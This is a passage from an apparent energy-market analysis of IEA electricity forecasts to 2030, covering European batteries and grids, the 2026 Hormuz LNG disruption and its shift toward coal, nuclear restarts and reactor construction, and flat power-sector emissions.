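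Such days are rare, but batteries no longer depend on them. The IEA estimates that battery projects cost around $150 per kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 40% less than a year earlier. At that price, a battery that stores one megawatt-hour costs about $150,000. With an average daily price gap of $60, it would earn around $22,000 a year and pay for itself in about seven years, before energy losses and financing costs. However, each new battery narrows the price gap, which reduces what later ones can earn.

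Europe has room for many more before that becomes a serious obstacle. Batteries make up 4% of its dispatchable capacity (the plants and storage that operators can call on when they choose), compared with 18% in Australia, according to the IEA's *Battery storage is scaling up and taking on a larger system role*. Australian wholesale prices were about 45% lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which the IEA credits to strong renewable output and new batteries that reduced the need for gas at peak times. South Australia still had negative prices in around 20% of hours in the first half of the year, so batteries there have evidently done more to lower high evening prices than to absorb the midday surplus.

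Germany's large batteries can store about 4 GWh, or roughly five minutes of the country's average electricity output. The energy company LEAG and the battery supplier Fluence are building a project that will add about another 4 GWh. Italy contracted 10 GWh for 2028 in its first storage auction and wants 50 GWh by 2030.

By 2030, large batteries could provide short-term flexibility in the EU for 20% less than new gas plants that run only at peak times, according to Ember's *Batteries and demand flexibility are ready to scale across the EU* (2026). But four-hour batteries cannot supply a country through a dark, windless week in winter or move electricity from June to January. Solar supplied about 23% of EU electricity in the second quarter of 2026 but only 8% in the first, judging by the shares in Eurostat's *54% of EU’s electricity came from renewables in Q2 2026* (2026) and *46% of EU’s electricity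 came from renewables in Q1 2026* (2026).

The IEA therefore expects gas to decline much more slowly than coal. Germany planned tenders in 2026 for up to 12 GW of dispatchable capacity, including 10 GW that can run for long periods. If those plants run for only a few hundred hours a year, Europe can keep a large gas fleet and still burn much less gas, but someone has to pay for plants that are idle most of the time.

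Consumers can also move their demand to hours with surplus power. From November 2025 through 2027, France is shifting some of its cheap off-peak hours to times when solar output is high. Worldwide, grid operators used only around 100 GW of flexible demand in 2024, about three-quarters of it in industry. Air conditioners alone account for around 600 GW of peak demand, and many could pause for a few minutes without anyone noticing. Most households have neither the equipment to respond automatically nor a tariff that rewards them for it. Some power plants can also adjust their output. In July and August 2025, French nuclear output fell as much as 13% below its daily average when demand was low and solar output was strong.

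Conditional grid connections are the quickest way to shorten the queue. An ordinary, or "firm", connection requires the grid to have room for a plant's full output at all times, so a line that is full for a few hours a year can block a new project. With a conditional, or "non-firm", connection, the developer connects sooner and accepts that the grid operator may limit the plant's output at certain times. The IEA estimates that such agreements could make room for 750–900 GW of projects at an advanced stage worldwide.

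Better use of existing lines could make room for another 450–700 GW, bringing the total to 1,200–1,600 GW. One method, dynamic line rating, sets a line's limit according to real-time conditions instead of using a fixed value. Wind and cold air cool a line, so it can often carry more than its fixed rating allows. The IEA puts the gain at 20–30% on suitable lines, within one to two years. Replacing the wires can add 50–100% but takes three to four years. New high-voltage lines take at least seven years, so most of those begun now won't be ready to help by 2030.

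The total is half or more of the global queue, but it overstates the electricity that grids would gain. Some of the projects are batteries, and the IEA assumes that regulators change their rules and grid companies install the equipment on time. Conditional connections also reduce waiting but lead to more curtailment. This is usually worthwhile for a solar park that loses a few midday hours, and a battery on the same site can save part of the lost output. The arrangement works badly if many parks connect behind the same bottleneck and all have to reduce output at once.

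### EU output in 2026

Renewables may not quite pass half of EU generation in 2026. Eurostat puts their share at 45.5% in the first quarter, up from 42.7% a year earlier, and at 54.1% in the second, down from 54.3%. The average of the two quarters rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The IEA puts the 2025 share at 48%, so the annual share has to rise by 2 points to reach 50%, which would require a gain of about 2.7 points in the second half of the year.

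The second quarter resembled 2025, with solar's share of all generation rising by more than 2 points and the other renewables together losing slightly more. Eurelectric, the federation of the European electricity industry, also found wind and hydropower weak in the first half of the year, according to Review Energy's *Renewable generation limits the impact of higher gas prices in Europe* (2026). Wind must have been weak mainly in the second quarter, because its share of generation rose from 18% to 20% in the first. But AleaSoft's *Gas and demand drive up European electricity market prices* (2026) reports record half-year wind output in France, Italy and Portugal.

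Germany then had a windy and sunny summer. Wind output rose by 16.6% in the third quarter and solar by 19.9%, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German renewable power share hits third-quarter high, but coal output also up* (2026). The renewable share rose only about 1 point from a year earlier, to 65.4%, because total output grew by 10.5%. Demand does not normally grow that fast, so Germany probably imported less electricity or exported more. Renewables will probably supply just under half of the EU's generation in 2026, unless their share rises more in other countries or the end of the year is very windy. Passing half in 2027 instead would make little difference to the forecast for 2030.

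Coal is further from the IEA's forecast. German coal-fired output rose by 15.8% in the third quarter, whereas the IEA forecasts that it will fall by an average of 21% a year. The IEA's *Global coal demand set to increase this year amid Middle East conflict* (2026) reports that expensive gas has increased coal use in Europe. If EU coal-fired output stayed level in 2026, it would have to fall by about 20% in each of the next four years to reach the 2030 figure. Planned closures make a steep fall possible, but gas also has to become cheaper again.

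The IEA forecasts that emissions from EU power plants will fall by nearly 45% by 2030, an average of about 11% a year. In July the agency expected a 5% fall in 2026, according to The Jordan Times' *Coal-fired power generation rising globally on Mideast war*. Emissions would then have to fall by an average of about 13% a year from 2027 to 2030.

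## Gas in the Middle East and the loss of supplies through the Strait of Hormuz

World gas-fired output rises by 2.6% a year in the February forecast, from 6,805 TWh in 2025 to 7,731 TWh in 2030, after growing by about 1.4% a year over the previous five years. The IEA attributes the faster growth mainly to rising demand in the United States and to Middle Eastern countries replacing oil with gas in their power plants. Three weeks after the forecast came out, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and LNG shipments through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped.

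In the forecast, Asia Pacific adds the most gas-fired output by 2030, at 344 TWh, followed by the Americas at 322 TWh and the Middle East at 307 TWh. Eurasia and Africa together add 141 TWh, while output in Europe falls by 187 TWh.

Growth in gas-fired output is most exposed to LNG prices in Asia. US plants burn gas from domestic wells, and most Middle Eastern plants burn gas from their own country or a neighbour. The IEA forecast that gas-fired output would rise by about 5% a year in China and 9.7% a year in India, partly because it expected LNG to become cheaper. It also expected Southeast Asia to add about 150 TWh. These countries produce gas too, but much of the additional supply would have to come by ship. More than a third of the world's net growth in gas-fired output was therefore at some risk if LNG stayed expensive.

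### Replacing oil in the Middle East

The table shows the IEA's February figures for the Middle East, which includes Iran, Iraq and Israel as well as the Gulf monarchies. "Oil and other" is almost entirely oil.

| Source | 2025 | 2030 (forecast) | Change | Share in 2025 | Share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 1,106 TWh | 1,413 TWh | +307 TWh | 69% | 77% |
| Oil and other | 359 TWh | 156 TWh | −203 TWh | 22% | 8% |
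| Renewables | 80 TWh | 208 TWh | +128 TWh | 5% | 11% |
| Nuclear | 50 TWh | 52 TWh | +2 TWh | 3% | 3% |
| Coal | 13 TWh | 12 TWh | −1 TWh | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 1,608 TWh | 1,841 TWh | +233 TWh | 100% | 100% |

The Middle East needs 233 TWh more electricity and generates 203 TWh less from oil. Gas supplies about 70% of the combined 436 TWh, and renewables, mostly solar, supply nearly all the rest.

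The decline of oil-fired generation depends on solar as well as on switching from oil to gas. In 2025 gas-fired output grew by 54 TWh, but total generation grew by 53 TWh, so rising demand absorbed almost all of the extra gas and oil-fired output fell by only 8 TWh. Gas-fired output is forecast to grow by 61 TWh a year, not much faster than in 2025, while oil-fired output falls by about 41 TWh a year. Oil declines faster in the forecast mainly because renewables add 26 TWh a year, up from 7 TWh in 2025, and partly because demand grows more slowly.

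Saudi Arabia accounts for most of the change. It uses about 31% of the Middle East's electricity, so it probably generates around 500 TWh a year. The IEA expects oil's share of Saudi generation to fall from 37% to 6% by 2030, while gas rises to 80% and renewables from 3% to about 15%. Oil-fired output would then fall by roughly 150 TWh, about three-quarters of the regional decline, and gas-fired output would rise by about 165 TWh.

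Saudi Arabia is making the switch mainly because it can export the oil it doesn't burn. An oil-fired plant uses about 1.7 barrels of crude per megawatt-hour, so 150 TWh takes around 250 million barrels a year, or 700,000 a day. At $70 a barrel, that oil would sell for more than $17 billion, though some of it is heavy fuel oil, which is worth less. Saudi Arabia exports no LNG, so using its gas at home costs it no comparable export income.

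Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Saudi Aramco, also plans to raise gas production by 60% by 2030 and is extending the pipelines that carry gas to power plants. Its $100 billion Jafurah field started producing in December 2025 at 450 million cubic feet a day and should reach 2 billion by 2030. Efficient plants burning 2 billion cubic feet a day would generate about 105 TWh a year, nearly two-thirds of the increase in Saudi gas-fired output. If the field is delayed, Saudi power plants could keep burning a good deal of oil.

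Saudi solar could also be delayed, but the IEA's forecast already allows for that. The government wants 130 GW of renewable capacity and half of the country's electricity from renewables by 2030. The IEA forecasts a renewable share of 15%, or about 87 TWh, which perhaps 40 GW of solar and wind could supply.

Gas-fired generation does not grow in every Gulf country. In the United Arab Emirates, renewables meet all the additional demand, and in Oman gas-fired output falls by about 10%. In Kuwait, which had blackouts in 2024 and 2025, gas use for power rises by 46% and oil use falls by 24%, while renewables supply only about 1% of electricity in 2030. Kuwait imports LNG, and because it lies inside the Gulf, cargoes from anywhere except Qatar and the Emirates must enter through the strait.

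### From lost cargoes to dearer electricity

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates ship their LNG through the Strait of Hormuz. Only nine loaded LNG tankers left the strait between the start of the war on 28 February 2026 and 9 June, according to MarineLink's *Fifth Qatari-Controlled LNG Tanker Exits Hormuz Strait* (2026). Iranian attacks also damaged export facilities. The IEA's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026) estimates that the two countries loaded 35 billion cubic metres less LNG between March and June than a year earlier.

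Producers elsewhere replaced about three-quarters of the lost LNG. New liquefaction plants in North America and Africa opened or increased output, and older ones in Africa, Asia and Russia received more gas. World LNG production therefore fell by only 4%, or 8 billion cubic metres. Even if efficient power plants would have burned all of the missing gas, they would have generated only about 40 TWh from it, or 2% of the world's gas-fired output over the four months.

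Gas prices rose by much more than 4%, because buyers had been expecting supply to grow and many could not quickly use less. In March, prices reached their highest monthly averages since January 2023. In the second quarter, gas averaged nearly $16 per million British thermal units in Europe, up 32% from a year earlier, and spot LNG in Asia averaged $17.50, up 45%. Asian buyers outbid European ones, so cargoes without a fixed destination went to Asia.

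Expensive gas changes which plants run, as it did in the United States in 2025. The table gives rough running costs in Europe. The pre-war gas price of about $11 is an assumption based on a comparison in Gas Outlook's *Renewables surpass coal in global power sector* (2026). The coal prices are Australian export prices from the IEA, which were $115 a tonne in February and $139 in June. The carbon price is €70 (about $80) a tonne, as in early 2025.

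| Cost per megawatt-hour | Before the war | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plant, fuel only | $77 | $112 |
| Gas plant, fuel and carbon | $107 | $142 |
| Coal plant, fuel only | $43 | $52 |
| Coal plant, fuel and carbon | $112 | $121 |

On these figures, an efficient gas plant in Europe was slightly cheaper to run than a coal plant before the war and about $20 more expensive afterwards. Gas's share of the EU's fossil-fired output fell from 58% in February to around 52% in March, according to IEA figures reported by the Russian news agency TASS. That shift was about 4 TWh in a month, less than 2% of the EU's electricity. Europe has closed so many coal plants that it can't switch much more generation from gas to coal.

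Carbon costs in Asia are low or absent, so coal was already much cheaper than spot LNG before the war, and price alone does not explain the switch from gas to coal. Government limits and long-term contracts that committed utilities to buying gas had probably limited the use of coal plants. Japan and Korea then lifted their restrictions on coal-fired power, and Thailand ordered retired coal units to restart. In slides from July, the IEA (2026) estimates that Asian gas demand fell by 4% between March and May, partly because of switching to coal and partly because fertiliser plants cut production.

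Higher gas prices then raised wholesale electricity prices. In most wholesale markets, every plant receives the price of the most expensive plant needed at that moment, which in Europe and Japan is often a gas plant. When gas costs more, the price of wind, nuclear and coal power therefore rises too. Average wholesale prices in the second quarter were more than 30% higher than a year earlier in both the EU and Japan, but less than 10% higher in India, where little electricity comes from gas.

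Poorer importers had less electricity, and it was more expensive. Pakistan and Bangladesh could not afford to outbid richer buyers for the remaining gas cargoes, and the IEA reports that fuel conservation measures there reduced electricity use. India's gas-fired output fell by about 15% in the first half of the year, according to IEA figures quoted by Gas Outlook, even though about 70% of the gas its power plants use is domestic. That output had already fallen by about 9% in 2025, before the war, so the February forecast of 9.7% annual growth required a sharp turnaround even without a crisis.

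### What the July update changed

In July 2026 the IEA revised its outlook for gas and coal but barely changed its outlook for renewables. The comparison with February's report is approximate because that report gives five-year average rates and no separate figure for 2026.

| | February forecast, average change per year, 2026–2030 | July forecast for 2026 | July forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
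| Electricity demand | +3.6% | +3.6% | +3.8% |
| Gas | +2.6% | About 0% | Rebound |
| Coal | −0.9% | +1.4% | Decline |
| Renewables | +8.4% | More than 8% | Share reaches 37% |

At the growth rate forecast in February, gas-fired output would have risen by about 177 TWh in 2026, but the July forecast removes all of that growth. The forecast for coal-fired output changes from a fall of about 97 TWh to a rise of about 150 TWh (1.4%, according to The Jordan Times), a swing of nearly 250 TWh. The lost gas growth can therefore explain at most about 70% of the change in coal. Weather, including weak wind in China, explains some of the rest. The switch to coal is the main reason the IEA now expects power-sector emissions to rise by 1% in 2026.

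The rebound in 2027 depends on the strait reopening. In its July gas report, the IEA assumed that the strait would reopen fully in the third quarter of 2026 and that undamaged facilities would be back to normal early in the fourth. In its coal update, it forecasts that world coal demand for all uses will fall by 0.4% in 2027 if LNG flows gradually recover and gas prices settle below their 2026 levels, but demand could rise again if they don't.

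### The strait in autumn 2026

The strait did not reopen as assumed. Iran lifted its blockade in mid-June after an interim agreement with the United States, but within days its Revolutionary Guards declared the strait closed again in response to Israeli strikes in Lebanon, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). A Qatari LNG tanker was attacked on 7 July, and the next Qatari cargo left only at the end of the month, according to The National's *Qatar sends first LNG shipment through Strait of Hormuz since tanker attack* (2026).

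In September, Qatari LNG shipments through the strait reached their highest level in more than two months, but traffic was still a small fraction of normal. *Qatar Boosts LNG Traffic Via Hormuz as Global Shortage Bites* (gCaptain, 2026) describes Qatar as growing more comfortable with the route. On 1 October, Gas Outlook (2026) described tankers "trickling out" while Iranian attacks on shipping continued.

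By November the IEA expected world LNG supply to fall by 3% in 2026, or nearly 20 billion cubic metres, the largest annual drop on record. It also expected severe disruption until at least the end of the year, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *IEA预计伊朗战争将致全球LNG产量创有记录以来最大年度降幅* (2026). The shortage had worsened somewhat since the July forecasts. Producers outside the Gulf had made up about two-thirds of the loss between March and October, down from three-quarters up to June.

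In early December, gas in Europe and Asia cost less than at its wartime peak but still more than twice as much as before the conflict, according to gCaptain's *Iran War to Create Lasting Risk Premium for LNG Flow, Vitol Says* (2026). In early August, at around $20, it had cost almost twice its pre-conflict price. If the two comparisons use similar pre-conflict prices, gas was at least as expensive in December as in August, and well above its second-quarter average.

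Europe also entered the winter with little gas in storage. MarineLink's *LNG Prices Projected to Spike; European Stocks Dwindle* (2026) reports that EU stores were 67% full in mid-September, a record low for the time of year. Gas for immediate delivery cost more than gas for later months, so companies would have lost money by buying it in summer to sell in winter. Europe will have to refill those stores in 2027, which will add to demand even if the strait reopens. The IEA's *Low storage buffers in Europe could prolong global gas market tightness* (2026) warns that the shortage could last well into that year, so the forecast rebound in gas-fired output is doubtful.

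The war's effect on electricity supply in the Gulf itself is less clear. The IEA's *Global demand for natural gas expected to contract this year* (2026) finds that Middle Eastern gas demand fell in the first half of 2026 because of tighter supply and damage to industries that use a lot of gas. An explosion in June at Qatar's Barzan facility, which supplies the domestic market, probably tightened supply further.

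The disruption could slow or speed up the switch away from oil. Crude that cannot leave the Gulf is cheap to burn at home, and wells that stop producing oil also stop producing the gas that comes up with it. But Saudi Arabia can export some crude through its pipeline to the Red Sea, and high prices make each exported barrel worth more. Once exports return to normal, the case for replacing oil with gas should be as strong as it was in February.

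### Does the shock help coal or renewables?

Much of the evidence so far suggests that coal is replacing the lost gas, since existing coal plants can raise their output quickly. Coal has also stayed fairly cheap. The Australian benchmark averaged $131 a tonne in August, compared with more than $400 at times during the 2022 energy crisis. In December 2025 the IEA expected world coal demand to fall slightly in 2026, but it now expects growth of 1.2%.

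Most of this would reverse if gas became cheap again. The IEA expects coal imports by Japan, Korea and the EU to resume their decline once the switching fades. New coal plants take years to build, so decisions made in 2026 would add little output by 2030. The longer-lasting risk is that governments keep old plants open as insurance. Claudio Ribeiro, head of LNG trading in Asia at the commodity trader Vitol, expects a supply-risk premium to become "a constant factor" in the price of LNG. If he is right, Asian governments will have a reason to keep coal plants available for longer than the IEA assumed in its February forecast.

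Renewables have reduced the effect of the lost gas supplies. Gas demand in the European members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by around 0.5% in the first half of 2026, which the IEA attributes largely to stronger renewable output. The agency also expects EU renewables to grow by more than demand in 2026 and 2027. But this growth comes from projects that developers planned before the war. The July forecast for world solar growth in 2026 is about 600 TWh, the same as before, and it has total renewables growing no faster than the February forecast did.

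Any acceleration in renewables would come later, because developers need time to build new solar parks. Rooftop panels are quicker to install. Pakistan imported about 17 GW of solar panels in 2024, after the previous gas crisis and high grid tariffs had made electricity expensive. Households and factories there now have a similar reason to buy more. Gas Outlook reports that European policymakers are trying to speed up electrification, but this raises electricity demand without necessarily raising renewable supply at the same time. It is reasonable to expect the crisis to speed up renewables, but there is little data yet to support this, whereas the increase in coal is already visible.

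Gas-fired generation has fallen furthest behind the IEA's forecast. If output is flat in 2026, it will have to grow by about 230 TWh a year, or 3.2%, to reach the IEA's figure for 2030. If it is also flat in 2027, it will have to grow by about 310 TWh a year, more than twice the increase in 2024. If it is flat only in 2026 and then grows at the original 2.6% a year, it will be about 190 TWh short in 2030.

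New LNG projects could still make up some of the lost supply. They could add more than 330 billion cubic metres of annual export capacity by 2030, about half of current world supply, according to EconoTimes' *IEA Forecasts 3% LNG Supply Drop as Gulf Disruption Delays Relief* (2026). Burning a fifth of that in efficient plants would generate enough electricity to meet all the growth in gas-fired generation that the IEA forecasts for Asia Pacific. But the IEA's *Gas Market Report, Q2-2026* (2026) expects the conflict to delay a significant amount of the new capacity. Buyers who install solar panels in the meantime may need less gas when it arrives.

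## Nuclear: record output, steady share

The world's nuclear plants generated 2,850 TWh in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and the IEA expects them to generate 3,279 TWh in 2030. This growth of 2.8% a year is more than double the 1.3% average from 2021 to 2025. Total generation is forecast to grow faster, at 3.4% a year, so nuclear's share slips from 8.9% to 8.7%.

### How large the record is

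Nuclear output rose by 33 TWh in 2025, or 1.2%, from 2,817 TWh in 2024. *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, gives a lower total of 2,702 TWh but almost the same increase, 35 TWh. The totals differ by about 5%, probably because the IEA counts gross output and the association counts only what plants supply to the grid.

Critics of the industry also agree that output has reached new highs. pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025) cites the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, an annual review overseen by the consultant Mycle Schneider, which puts output at 2,677 TWh in 2024, up from the previous record of 2,663 TWh in 2006. The World Nuclear Association's *Preface to World Nuclear Performance Report 2025* (2025) gives 2,667 and 2,660 TWh for the same years. The Deep Dive's *Global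 Nuclear Power Generation Hits All-Time High in 2025* (2026) gives 2021 as the previous peak in the IEA's data. The new record is at most 33 TWh above the previous one, whichever year that was.

Nuclear output in 2025 was only 1.6% above its 2006 level by the association's count, while total world electricity generation was about two-thirds higher. Nuclear's share has fallen from around 17% in the mid-1990s to 9%. To keep its 2025 share in 2030, nuclear would have to generate about 94 TWh more that year than the IEA forecasts, which would take roughly 13 GW of extra reactors.

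### What raised output in 2025

The IEA attributes the increase to restarts in Japan, higher output in France and new reactors in China and other countries. China's output rose the most, by 7.7% or about 35 TWh, roughly as much as the net increase for the whole world. France added around 11 TWh and Japan around 9 TWh, but losses elsewhere cancelled these gains. Belgium closed three reactors during the year and Taiwan closed its last one in May. Output also fell by about 1.5% in both Korea and India, even though India connected a new reactor to the grid.

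The table shows the IEA's regional figures in TWh and the changes calculated from them. The regions do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Region | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 (forecast) | Change, 2024–2025 | Change, 2025–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Pacific | 818 | 849 | 1,214 | +31 | +365 |
| Americas | 941 | 941 | 952 | 0 | +11 |
| Europe | 785 | 777 | 812 | −8 | +35 |
| Eurasia | 218 | 223 | 222 | +5 | −1 |
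| Middle East | 48 | 50 | 52 | +2 | +2 |
| Africa | 8 | 10 | 26 | +2 | +16 |
| World | 2,817 | 2,850 | 3,279 | +33 | +429 |

The fleet hardly grew in 2025. The World Nuclear Association counts three new grid connections and seven closures. *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge* (Green, 2026) uses data from the Status Report, which include a fourth new reactor and show 4.4 GW of additions and 2.8 GW of closures, a net gain of 1.6 GW. Green, who campaigns against nuclear power for Friends of the Earth Australia, calls the year "underwhelming". According to RenewEconomy, the same data show 404 reactors operating at the start of 2026, 34 fewer than at the 2002 peak.

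Output rose anyway because reactors ran more. Their average capacity factor, the share of what they would produce at full power all year, rose from 82.9% to 83.7%, which added about 26 TWh a year. Some of that gain probably came from the seven reactors connected to the grid in 2024, which had their first full year of operation in 2025.

### Where the growth to 2030 comes from

Asia Pacific accounts for 85% of the forecast increase in nuclear output, and China alone for about 40%, or roughly 170 TWh. Output stays level in the United States and the European Union, so the US share of the world's nuclear electricity falls from 29% to 25% and the EU share from 23% to 20%, while China's rises from 17% to 20%. Europe's 35 TWh increase must come almost entirely from outside the EU, probably in large part from Türkiye, which is building its first nuclear plant. Egypt is also building its first, which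 probably explains most of the growth in Africa.

Japan is the second-largest contributor, adding nearly 90 TWh if its 2025 output was about 95 TWh. India's contribution is less clear because *Electricity 2026* gives two growth rates, 15% a year in its supply chapter and 12% in its regional chapter. Starting from about 55 TWh, India would add 55 TWh at 15% or 42 TWh at 12%.

### Restarting reactors in Japan

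Japan shut down its reactors after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Restarting one avoids the cost of building a new plant, but the owner first has to satisfy stricter safety standards, which can mean building sea walls and strengthening the plant against earthquakes. The regulator reviews the changes, and in practice the local governor must also consent.

Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Japan's largest nuclear plant, took about 14 years to restart. The regional governor agreed to the restart in November 2025, the regional assembly backed him in December, and the regulator approved the start-up on 21 January 2026. The 1,356 MW unit could generate about 10 TWh a year. Unit 7, which is the same size, has passed its safety review, but its owner had to postpone the restart after missing an October 2025 deadline to build a back-up facility against terrorist attacks.

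The IEA expects Japanese nuclear output to grow by 14% a year, which would nearly double it by 2030. Japan had restarted 14 of its 33 operable reactors when the report came out. If output per reactor stayed the same, about 27 would have to be running in 2030 to meet that forecast.

The report names only four candidates for restart in Japan: the two units at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Tomari 3, which its owner hopes to restart in 2027, and Tokai 2, where safety work was due to finish in 2026. Together they could generate about 34 TWh a year. The other 55 TWh or so would have to come from further restarts or from reactors already back in service running more of the time. That 55 TWh is about an eighth of the forecast world increase in nuclear output, and it looks like the weakest part of the nuclear forecast. The IEA warns that delays could reduce Japan's growth.

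### Getting more from existing reactors in France

France raised its output much faster by restarting existing reactors, many of which were out of service in 2022 and 2023. As they returned, French output rose by 40 TWh in 2024, most of the world's 66 TWh increase that year, according to the World Nuclear Association. French output rose another 3% in 2025, to its highest level since 2019. Better management of planned and unplanned outages helped, as did a new reactor at Flamanville, which joined the grid in late 2024 after 17 years of construction.

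A recovery like this can add tens of terawatt-hours within two or three years, but only until the fleet is running normally. The IEA assumes French output will dip slightly in 2026 and then return to its 2025 level. Hot weather can also reduce output, because reactors need river water or seawater for cooling. During the summer heat of 2025, 17 of France's 18 nuclear plants had forced or planned reductions.

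Keeping old reactors open for longer mainly prevents output from falling. Age does not seem to be much of an obstacle. The World Nuclear Association finds no general decline in capacity factors among older reactors, and 46 operable reactors began running more than 50 years ago. Governments can still close them, however. Spain is currently scheduled to close four reactors between 2027 and 2030, which would remove about 30 TWh a year, but the government has not made a final decision. Keeping all four open would add the equivalent of 7% of the forecast increase in world nuclear output.

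Extending the life of reactors can also reduce output temporarily. Canada plans to take four reactors at its Pickering plant out of service for refurbishment at the end of 2026. The IEA expects the country's nuclear output to fall, then recover to about its 2025 level by 2030 as refurbished reactors at two other plants return to service.

### Building reactors in China

New reactors add the most electricity, but they take the longest to plan and build. Of two reactors that joined the grid in 2025, China's Zhangzhou 2 took 62 months to build and India's Rajasthan 7 took 163 months. The World Nuclear Association links the shorter Chinese time to building standardised designs in series.

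Even at China's construction speed, a reactor started in 2026 would probably not run before 2031, so growth from new reactors up to 2030 depends almost entirely on projects already under way. Reactors under construction worldwide total 82 GW, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Executive Summary* (2026). China is building about 42 GW of this across 37 reactors, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026).

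The IEA expects China to add almost 30 GW of nuclear capacity between 2026 and 2030. This seems realistic, since it requires China to finish about 70% of its current projects in five years. Running at 90% of full power, 30 GW would generate about 235 TWh a year, well above the forecast increase of 170 TWh in Chinese nuclear output. Reactors that open late in 2030 add little to that year's output, so part of the increase comes after 2030.

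Most large projects in countries with less recent experience will not be operating by 2030. Poland began preparatory work on its first nuclear plant in October 2025 and aims for commercial operation in 2033.

### Slower growth in 2026 and a forecast rebound

In July 2026 the IEA said nuclear output would grow more slowly that year because of maintenance outages and delays to new reactors. It expects growth of more than 4% in 2027, as the delayed projects finish, China and India add more reactors, and output stays strong in the United States and France.

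One slow year would make the 2030 forecast only slightly harder to reach if growth then rebounds. If nuclear output grew by 1% in 2026 and 4% in 2027, it would reach about 2,990 TWh, only about 20 TWh below the February forecast for that year. It would then have to grow by 3.1% a year to reach the 2030 figure.

A 4% rise is about 115 TWh in one year, compared with 83 TWh in 2024 and 33 TWh in 2025. China's nuclear output grew by 9–22% in the months from August to October 2026, which gives some support to a rise of that size. Growth of 15% over a full year would add more than 70 TWh in China alone, though the growth in those three months may partly reflect the timing of maintenance.

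The IEA's recent forecasts of nuclear growth have been too high, which is a reason for caution about its forecast for 2030. In January 2024 it forecast about 2,900 TWh for 2025 and 2,959 TWh for 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *IEA "Due to Green Transition... Next Year’s Nuclear Power Generation to Reach Record High"*. Actual output in 2025 was 50 TWh lower, and if growth in 2026 is below 2025's 1.2%, output that year will be at least 75 TWh lower than forecast. Down To Earth's *Global power demand to rise much faster over 2025-26 than past decade* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the agency still expected growth to average 2% over 2025 and 2026. If output in 2030 falls short of the forecast by a similar amount, nuclear's share will be a little lower still.

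### US restarts and small modular reactors

Demand from data centres has revived interest in nuclear power in the United States. Companies are restarting three closed plants and developing small modular reactors (SMRs). An SMR usually has a capacity of up to about 300 MW, compared with 1,000 MW or more for most new reactors. Developers hope to make many of the parts in factories, which could shorten construction and put less money at risk in each project.

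The table lists the restarts and some of the new reactors. Most dates come from the IEA's February report and are the developers' targets. TerraPower's reactor is slightly larger than the usual limit for an SMR.

| Project | Type | Capacity | Main customer or partner | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | Restart | 805 MW | Rural electricity cooperatives | Early 2027 |
| Crane (formerly Three Mile Island 1), Pennsylvania | Restart | 880 MW | Microsoft | 2027 |
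| Duane Arnold, Iowa | Restart | 624 MW | Google | Early 2029 |
| Oklo Aurora, Idaho | New | 50–75 MW | Local data centres | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| TerraPower, Wyoming | New | 345 MW | – | 2030 |
| Kairos Hermes 2, Tennessee | New | Up to 50 MW | Google, through the local grid | 2030 |
| X-energy, Texas | New | 320 MW | Dow, a chemicals company | 2030s |

Palisades is the closest to restarting. Its previous owner closed it in May 2022, and its current owner, Holtec, began loading fuel at the end of August 2026. Work stopped in September after a fuel assembly tilted inside the reactor, and engineers had to build a special machine to retrieve it. All 204 assemblies are now in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026).

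Holtec still has to test the safety systems at Palisades, heat the reactor to operating temperature, start the nuclear reaction and connect the generator to the grid. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, predicted a restart by the end of 2026 and hoped for one by the end of November (Arney, 2026, *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*). The plant had not restarted by 30 November. Holtec's own aim of early 2027, which was reported before the fuel problem (Symonds, 2026, *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor*), looks more likely.

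Together the three restarted plants could generate about 18 TWh a year. The IEA forecasts that US nuclear output will grow by only about 10 TWh by 2030, so it probably allows for some delay or for lower output at other plants. The two restarts with technology companies as customers would supply about 12 TWh, less than 6% of the roughly 215 TWh of extra generation that the IEA forecasts US data centres will need by 2030.

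SMRs would add much less. If Oklo, TerraPower and Kairos all met their targets, their reactors would total at most 470 MW and generate less than 4 TWh in a full year, under 2% of what the data centres need. Two of the three are not due until 2030, so they might run for only part of that year. They are also among the first reactors of their kind, which makes delays more likely. The IEA expects new US SMR capacity to arrive just after its forecast period and says success depends on government support, timely design reviews and financing.

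Small modular reactors can power a few data centres at most this decade. Contracts with technology companies can make new supply seem closer than it is, because some cover existing plants. In 2025, for example, Meta agreed to buy the output of the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois. Such a contract can keep a plant from closing but adds little electricity to the grid. Contracts for new reactors could add more supply in the 2030s, although the amounts agreed so far are modest. Google's agreement with Kairos covers 500 MW by 2035, enough for about 4 TWh a year.

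## Why emissions stay flat while low-emissions supply grows

Power plants emitted 13,886 million tonnes of CO2 in 2025, around 40% of the world's total. The IEA expects them to emit 13,644 million tonnes in 2030, only 1.7% less, even though it expects renewables and nuclear to generate 5,754 TWh more that year than in 2025. That increase is about a third more than the US power sector generates in a year today.

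### Growth and carbon intensity nearly cancel

Emissions equal generation multiplied by carbon intensity, the grams of CO2 emitted per kilowatt-hour generated. The table applies this to the world totals.

| World | 2025 | 2030 (forecast) | Change over five years | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 32,001 TWh | 37,875 TWh | +18.4% | +3.4% |
| Carbon intensity | 434 g/kWh | 360 g/kWh | −17.0% | −3.7% |
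| CO2 emissions | 13,886 million tonnes | 13,644 million tonnes | −1.7% | −0.4% |

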